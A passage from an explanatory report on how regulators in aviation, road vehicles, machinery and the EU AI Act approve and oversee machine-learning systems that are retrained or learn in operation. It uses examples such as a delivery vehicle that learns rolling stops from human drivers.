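Testing alone cannot support the strictest figure. An airline would need about three billion approaches without a failure, which would take more than 8,000 years at 1,000 approaches a day. Engineers therefore rely heavily on evidence about how the software was designed and checked.

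The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. It requires engineers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results. They also trace the code back to the requirements to make sure all of it has a purpose. If a requirement says that a warning must sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, a reviewer can find the lines that compare the height and check the wheels.

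Nobody can do the same for a neural network. A reviewer can't, for example, point to the weight that recognises a runway in fog. Durand and colleagues point out that a network may have millions of weights, that different inputs activate different parts of it, and that the weights come from training data rather than from physics or written requirements.

Writing the requirements is also harder. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers can't describe in words every way a runway might look in different weather and light. They use millions of images instead, and then have to show that the images represent the conditions the aircraft will fly in. Training can also produce unintended behaviour that the usual reviews wouldn't find.

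Both teams look for ways to approve such networks, but only frozen ones. Vidot and colleagues expect that existing regulations could stay the same for models trained before installation, although the technical standards would have to change. Durand and colleagues propose treating the network as a black box. The developer would preserve the exact weights and a separate set of test data, then estimate how often the network fails across its intended operating conditions. Conventional software would monitor the network's output and keep it within limits.

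This approach is reasonable for the runway detector, because testing can measure its permitted failure rate. It is much less convincing for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, because no practical test could measure a rate of one in a billion. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that European regulators consider an estimate of the failure rate necessary but not sufficient.

They exclude learning in operation because the aircraft would then be using "an unverified model" instead of the preserved copy.

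### The American and European positions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes software that changes its behaviour in operation from software that doesn't. Durand and colleagues credit the FAA's 2016 report on adaptive systems with defining this boundary. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls the first kind "learning" AI and the second "learned" AI. A learned system finishes training before use, though the developer can later replace it with another fixed version.

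The FAA would class a landing aid trained on a million recorded approaches as learned AI. It would be learning AI only if it adjusted itself after installation. The FAA's roadmap describes how the agency intends to develop its methods, starting with simpler uses, but it doesn't give developers a procedure for certifying a system that learns in flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also began with frozen systems. In its 2024 guidance on AI that assists people or works alongside them, the agency left learning in operation for later and assumed that the developer would have frozen the model by the time of approval. EASA and the company Daedalean had earlier proposed a process called "learning assurance", in which the developer checks the data and the trained model, then separately checks the version installed on the aircraft. With continual learning, someone would have to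 repeat at least part of that process whenever the weights changed.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, partly to meet the EU AI Act, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves other methods, including reinforcement learning, for later work. As a proposal, it did not create a way to approve aircraft systems that learn in use.

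Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint process for certifying aviation products that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, and the two bodies planned to limit the first edition to models trained before installation. Publication alone wouldn't give it legal force. Durand and colleagues explain that aviation authorities recognise such standards as acceptable ways to comply, then agree with each applicant which ones to use.

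### The safety cost of freezing

The case for freezing a system is strongest where a failure could kill many people and nobody has time to intervene. A doctor can often question an AI's reading of an X-ray, while a pilot may have only seconds to notice a bad command near the ground. Aircraft of the same type also share software, so one bad update could affect all of them.

A frozen system can still become less safe when the world around it changes. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The paper considers only models that stay fixed in operation, but monitoring showed that the system had begun to encounter vehicles and conditions missing from its training data.

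Suppose a system like this detects 98% of familiar vehicles and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If every vehicle is familiar at first, it misses 2%. Once unfamiliar vehicles make up a tenth of the total, the same software misses 5.8%. The failure rate can therefore rise even when the approval requires the weights to stay fixed.

Letting the system learn in flight might not help. Nobody on the aircraft is likely to label unfamiliar vehicles correctly, so the system would have to learn from its own guesses and could become more confident in its mistakes. It is safer to retrain it in batches on the ground, with people labelling those vehicles. The system then stays frozen during flights but doesn't go years without an update.

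The remaining drawback is delay. Aviation authorities could reduce it by following the FDA's example and approving a limited kind of retraining in advance, with fixed tests and a separate set of data. Sridhar and colleagues propose a stricter approach for low-risk systems, in which the developer monitors the model after approval and significant updates trigger a review and possibly recertification. Their case study had no structured process for such updates, which shows how easily a developer can plan for the first approval without planning for what comes after it.

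The scoring method also needs care. The overall score is a weighted average of scores for development, testing, quality assurance and version control, and 80 to 90 counts as "strong assurance". If the four had equal weight, a system could score 40 on testing and 100 on the rest and still reach 85. An authority that approved updates in advance would need to set a minimum score for each part and allow no violations of hard rules.

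For small networks, a certified region like the one in SafeAdapt might eventually let regulators approve a range of weights instead of a single set. That would fit the FDA's approach and could address part of aviation's objection to unverified models, but SafeAdapt has so far been tested only in small grid worlds. A fixed checker that can override the learner, as in run-time assurance, is closer to current aviation practice.

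### What a developer would have to submit

A developer whose system learns from people needs evidence about those people as well as the software. The patient monitor could learn from nurses who ignore alarms. A landing aid could learn from pilots who continue approaches that their airline's rules require them to abandon. The table shows what each developer might submit.

| Subject | Patient monitor, under an FDA change plan | Landing aid, under current aviation practice |
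|---|---|---|
| Permitted learning | A list of changes, with their limits, frequency and sites | Training before installation, with no changes in flight |
| Observed behaviour | How nurses' actions become training data, and who decides whether an alarm was false | Records of which flights the developer used, with correct labels where pilots broke the rules |
| Safety evidence | Pass marks for false alarms, sensitivity and high-risk groups, using separate test data | A hazard analysis, an assurance level, separate test data and an estimated failure rate |
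| Effects on the rest of the product | Risks from each change and from all of them together | Checks of the installed model and of the conventional software that limits its output |
| Updates | Release procedures, user notices, monitoring and criteria for restoring an older version | Version control and a new assessment of each significant change |

In both cases, the developer should define the correct answer independently of what most people do. If 80% of pilots continue an approach that the rules require them to abandon, the test should still count continuing as an error. The developer should also include enough of these approaches in the test data. Otherwise, a landing aid could get an excellent average score from thousands of ordinary landings without showing that it can identify approaches that should be abandoned.

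If the monitor's developer wanted it to learn automatically, the plan would also have to define the boundaries of each update and the tests the software runs on itself. The FDA encourages developers to discuss such plans before they apply. The landing aid's developer has no comparable standard route, so it would have to persuade the FAA or EASA to accept a new method of showing compliance, including evidence that the aircraft would stay safe after every change the system could make to itself. Until an authority accepts one, the developer can record pilots' behaviour in flight but has to train the system on the ground.

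## Getting approval for road vehicles and machinery that learn

Regulators of road vehicles, like aviation authorities, have built their rules around software that stays the same between releases. Their newest rules are two United Nations documents on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted both in June 2026, on the 24th according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026).

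Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two documents share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. GTR 26 is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. It comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

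Both cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. Neither covers driver assistance that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's FSD. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists goods vehicles among the types that Regulation 185 covers, so a manufacturer could use it to seek approval for the delivery vehicle.

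### What a manufacturer has to show

Neither document relies mainly on pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describe the main requirements, and the last column of the table applies them to the delivery vehicle.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must have | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life | A procedure for deciding which drivers' records may train the next version |
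| Safety case | Claims about safety, with arguments and evidence for each | A claim that the vehicle stops at stop signs, with the test results behind it |
| Testing | Simulation, track tests and road tests, with evidence that the simulations are credible | Evidence that simulated stop signs look like real ones in rain and at night |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Ways to monitor vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities | A count of rolling stops across the fleet after each update |
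| Data storage | Protected records of safety-related events | Records that let an investigator work out why a vehicle didn't stop |

The most important part of getting approval is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer has to describe that use in detail, including the roads, speeds, weather and lighting the system can handle. It then has to show that any remaining risk is reasonable.

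Sidley notes that the draft of GTR 26 set no numerical performance requirements. A typical clause is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer must therefore propose its own limit for behaviour such as rolling stops and persuade a reviewer that the limit is strict enough. Under Regulation 185, the reviewer is the national authority that approves vehicle types. Countries recognise one another's approvals, so if one authority accepts a weak argument, the vehicle could end up on roads in many countries.

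A safety case suits software that changes because it can include evidence about the training data, the update gate and the fleet's record. A fixed track test would cover the same few manoeuvres every time, and a developer could train a system to pass them. But the manufacturer has to revise the safety case after each update, because the old test results describe an older version.

The rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to both learned and hand-written driving systems, but some governments doubt that this is enough. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN's working group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model turns camera images into driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that nobody can see how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators might not find the root cause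 of an accident. Japan also acknowledged benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps.

### Traffic law and the careful driver

Inside Global Tech reports that both documents require the system to comply with traffic law and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer can't meet either requirement by showing that most local drivers roll through stop signs. If 80% of them do, a vehicle that rolls through half the time complies more often than the average local driver but still breaks the law at half the stop signs it reaches.

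The comparison with a careful driver is more open to dispute than the duty to obey the law. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine what a careful driver does, allowing for national differences, and could choose among several approaches. If a manufacturer based its careful driver on ordinary traffic records, its test would count rolling stops as careful driving.

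Chinese researchers and officials have worked on testing compliance with traffic rules, which is easier to measure than careful driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and checks 398 criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. It holds automated vehicles to the same rules as human drivers. A developer could repeat these checks after every update to see which rules the system had become worse at following, which a general comparison with a careful driver wouldn't show.

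### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. A country can accept the regulation but give notice that it won't apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, but the six-month period comes from the formal notification.

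GTR 26 binds manufacturers in a country only after that country completes its own rulemaking, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the government will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it can't adopt the text only has to explain why in writing. NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of different jurisdictions. It is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

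China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) already require a safety management system and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime.

The first applicants under Regulation 185 may have to apply without official guidance. The guidance document, which explains each requirement with examples, was still a draft in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says it will be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest. Some countries wanted it sooner, but others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

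### Which updates need a new approval

UN vehicle regulations normally require a manufacturer to tell the approval authority about changes to an approved type. The authority then decides whether the existing approval can cover them. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, sets out the details for software. It requires the manufacturer to run an audited software update management system, with a certificate that lasts at most three years.

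Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer also gives the approved software an identification number, which must change when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read this number from the vehicle to check that the software is an approved version.

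Batch retraining fits this procedure well, because the developer can submit each new version that changes how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that learns on the road doesn't fit, because its weights might change every night. Its identification number would then no longer correspond to its behaviour, and the manufacturer would have no finished version to submit.

By early 2021, an expert had told GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles under the UN's WP.29, that regulators needed to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In 2022, GRVA took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the expert from OICA, the international association of carmakers, supported this. An expert from the UN's telecommunications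 agency went further and said developers would have to freeze and test AI software before deploying it.

WP.29 endorsed a softer version in June 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises its recommendation that software updates from AI should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The text began as a draft resolution, but GRVA renamed it a guidance document because the work was still at an early stage. As guidance, it doesn't bind manufacturers the way Regulation 156 does.

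The recommendation rightly focuses on changes to *functions*, since a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. But "significantly" needs a threshold. An increase in rolling stops from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 may look negligible, yet it doubles the number of violations. Because small changes add up, the threshold also has to apply to all changes since the last approval combined.

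A later document on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, assumes that systems are not trained incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, assess and release under Regulation 156. This describes how the industry works and does not cover what should happen if a manufacturer wants to train differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group working on the driving rules has left "system updates and thresholds" for later, so it is not yet settled when an update needs fresh approval, even for ordinary retraining.

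### The Dutch proposal

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities handle updates by approving the manufacturer's process for developing AI instead of approving each new model again. The process, called an AI Management System, would cover data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as an addition to the management systems that manufacturers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The AI Management System would also make special tests for each AI product unnecessary.

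This approach is attractive because it is faster. If a delivery vehicle starts misreading a new kind of road sign, a three-month wait for approval means three more months of misread signs. A regulator with a few specialists can't examine every model from every manufacturer, and a test written for today's networks may not suit the next generation. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems*, a paper from the engineering society SAE, also argues that static approval frameworks are becoming inadequate for vehicles that learn.

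Other documents before the same UN groups give reasons for caution. The 2025 proposal to set up the UN's expert group on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warned that approval authorities and the technical services that test for them had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. Until auditors can judge the process, they can't safely rely on it instead of judging the product. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has listed risks in the process itself, including poor control of changes, safety procedures that deteriorate over time, and testers who aren't independent of the developers. Japan's worries about end-to-end models are another reason for caution, since a well-run company can still release a model whose faults nobody understands.

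A rough calculation shows what a second check could be worth. Suppose a manufacturer releases an update every week, one candidate in ten weakens the stop rule, and its own process catches 95% of those. Each week then has a 0.5% chance of putting a bad version on the road. Over the three years that a software update certificate can last, there would be 156 updates, and the chance that at least one bad version gets through would be

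1 − (1 − 0.005)^156 ≈ 54%

If the authority also examined each update and caught half of what the manufacturer missed, the chance would fall to about 32%. If each examination took three months, the manufacturer could release only 12 updates in three years, and the chance would fall to about 3%, but vehicles would stay on the road with known faults for longer.

The Dutch proposal is therefore more convincing for some updates than for others. An update that improves estimates of parking time, or detects more road signs without getting worse at anything else, hardly needs an official's attention. For changes to how the vehicle enters a junction, the authority could approve limits and tests in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, and require a new approval only if an update goes outside them. An audit of the process would still be useful, but the manufacturer would also have to show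 that each version passed the tests.

The UN groups are unlikely to decide soon. Their AI experts have until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An early draft suggested that existing rules might need review to cover testing and updating AI. GRVA expects intermediate proposals for amending the driving rules by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, also according to GlobalAutoRegs.

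### Learning machines in factories and warehouses

The depot where the delivery vehicle loads its parcels may also use robots that learn. In the EU, these robots come under a different law, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes vehicles that need road type approval but covers machinery mounted on them, such as a lifting arm.

Suppose a depot robot carries parcels between shelves and learns its routes by watching workers with trolleys. Many workers take a shortcut through an area reserved for people on foot. The robot could learn the shortcut the same way the vehicle learns rolling stops.

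Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves. For the exceptions, listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, they must involve an independent assessor called a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. It also includes machinery with such a system built in, though the notified body then assesses only that system. A learned detector that stops a robot when a person is close is a safety component, but software that learns faster routes usually isn't, unless people's safety depends on the route.

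Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, sets three special conditions for the control systems of self-evolving machinery that can act with some autonomy. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make sure the records remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

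For control systems generally, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this expressly includes changes during a learning phase. In effect, the law sets an autonomy boundary, so the depot robot may learn which shelf to visit first but may not learn to enter the area for people on foot. Control systems must also keep a log of the safety software versions installed after sale for five years after each installation.

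A fixed checker can keep the robot inside its movement space by comparing the robot's position with a map and stopping it at the boundary, whatever it has learned from the workers. The robot could still learn to pass people too fast within that space, so the manufacturer also needs speed and distance limits.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could develop as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intends. This makes it difficult for the manufacturer to argue as a defence after an accident that the robot had learned something new since its sale. A manufacturer that chose to let the robot learn from workers should have foreseen that some workers take short cuts.

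### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether it covers a model that learned before sale and has been frozen since. If it does, many ordinary products need an independent assessment by a notified body, such as a camera that uses a neural network to stop a press when it detects a hand. If it doesn't, the camera's manufacturer can often do the assessment.

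On the narrow reading, only a system that can still change after sale is self-evolving. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen network keeps giving the same output for the same input. It also fits the requirements in Annex III about learning phases and intended evolution, which would have little purpose for a model that can't learn. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered AI systems that perform safety functions in general, and the final text replaced that wording with the narrower phrase.

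The broad reading is based on the words "using machine learning approaches". A frozen network's behaviour evolved during training, and no engineer wrote it. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe concerns about systems that depend on data and are opaque, and freezing a network changes neither. A camera system trained without images of gloved hands may fail to detect one whether or not it keeps learning.

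The text better supports the narrow reading, but that reading has an odd result for frequent retraining. A robot that adjusts its own person detector every night would need assessment by a notified body, while one that receives a newly trained detector from its manufacturer every night might not, although its behaviour could change just as much. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the dispute can ask for the independent assessment anyway, or keep the safety function in a conventional component, such as a laser scanner with fixed rules, and use the learned model only to make the robot more cautious.

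A customer can also take on a manufacturer's duties, including the assessment, by making a "substantial modification" to a machine. A warehouse company does this if it retrains the robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the robot needs further protective measures of the kind the regulation specifies.

### What the EU AI Act adds

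The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the most explicit European rules on systems that keep learning, but they don't apply directly to the delivery vehicle. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's main safety requirements into account when it writes rules for vehicles that need type approval. Those requirements are therefore a useful guide to what developers of such vehicles may later have to meet.

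In the original Act, a learned safety component that needed a notified body under machinery law was also a high-risk AI system, so its manufacturer had to satisfy both laws. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to stop applying the Act directly to machinery and to let the Commission add AI requirements to machinery law instead. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in the regulated products that the Act still covers directly.

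Suppose a recruitment agent reads applications, chooses people for interview and learns from whom the recruiters hire. Before selling it, the provider (the Act's word for the developer or seller) has to assess whether it meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider has to repeat the assessment if a later change is a substantial modification. A change counts as one if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with those requirements and the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment.

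If a system keeps learning, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance. The provider has to describe these changes in the technical documentation, along with how the system will stay compliant. The recruitment agent could, for instance, adjust the weight it gives to different kinds of work experience, within set limits. Predicting which employees will resign would require a new assessment, because that is a new purpose.

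This resembles the FDA's change plan, except that providers assess themselves for most uses on the Act's list, so no outside body has to read the plan before the system goes on sale. A provider could write limits so wide that almost any change would count as planned. An authority could object later, but by then the system might have rejected thousands of applicants.

The Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose two equally qualified groups each supply half the applicants, but past recruiters preferred one group, and the system has learned to give it 60% of the interviews. New recruiters with no preference then hire from the people they meet, so 60% of the hires come from that group, and the system learns the same split again in the next round of training. The provider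 could reduce this risk, for example, by sometimes choosing interviewees without the system and training it only on those cases.

A fleet of delivery vehicles that trained on its own rolling stops would create a similar loop. But the feedback rule doesn't cover the first step, when a vehicle copies people's rolling stops, because those violations aren't outputs of the system. A developer has to prevent this copying through the general requirements on training data, accuracy and risk management.

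### Who has to act when the vehicle rolls through

Suppose the delivery vehicle's manufacturer has approval under Regulation 185 and releases a version retrained on fleet records. Within a week, rolling stops rise from one in 10,000 stop signs to one in 100. The table shows who would have to act, with the other systems for comparison.

| System | Who has to detect the change | Who must hear about it | What needs a new assessment |
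|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle under Regulation 185 | The manufacturer, by monitoring the fleet | The approval authority | Any new version that affects an approved function, before release |
| The same vehicle in the United States | The manufacturer | NHTSA, within five working days of the manufacturer finding a safety defect | Nothing in advance, because the manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself |
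| Depot robot in the EU | The manufacturer | National authorities, if the robot presents a risk | Changes that could affect a safety component that a notified body approved |
| Recruitment agent in the EU | The provider, with help from the company using it | National authorities, normally within 15 days for a serious incident | Any substantial modification |

The manufacturer would notice the change quickly if it counted rolling stops, because the fleet would go from 20 a day to 2,000. If it counted only crashes, noticing could take more than a year, because at the assumed rate of one collision per million rolling stops, the fleet would have one about every 500 days. Regulation 185 leaves the manufacturer to propose many of its own indicators, so the safety case should commit it to measuring violations.

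The company that operates the vehicles may learn of the problem first, from a customer's complaint or a police report. It should tell the manufacturer, which is responsible for monitoring and reporting under the UN rules. The manufacturer would struggle to argue that 2,000 rolling stops a day at empty junctions aren't safety-relevant, because the vehicle no longer does what its approval requires. EU vehicle law also requires a manufacturer to take corrective action and inform the authority immediately if its vehicles don't conform to their approval or present a serious risk.

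The manufacturer then has to explain how the version got onto the road. If it told the authority that the update changed junction behaviour and obtained approval, the tests missed the fault, and the manufacturer and the authority have to find out why. If it decided that the update affected no approved function, its assessment under Regulation 156 was wrong, and the authority should examine how the manufacturer made similar decisions. The quickest remedy is to restore the last approved version. A version retrained to stop properly is a new update that changes how the vehicle behaves at junctions, so it needs approval before release.

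The problem would be worse if each vehicle had learned on its own, because the authority would have seen none of the resulting versions. GRVA took the view in 2022 that each version needed approval before it controlled a vehicle. On that view, the manufacturer would have broken the rules as soon as the first vehicle's system changed, even if that vehicle still stopped at every sign.

Responsibility is less clear if one company makes the van and another supplies the driving system. In October 2026 the United Kingdom presented ideas for approving driving systems separately from vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this could avoid repeating the same assessment for every van model, but that suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could be uncertain. The supplier would hold the training records and the van maker might hold the road data, in which case neither company could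 find the cause of the rolling stops on its own. The contract should state who monitors violations and who can order a rollback.

The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Shared learning makes such failures more likely.
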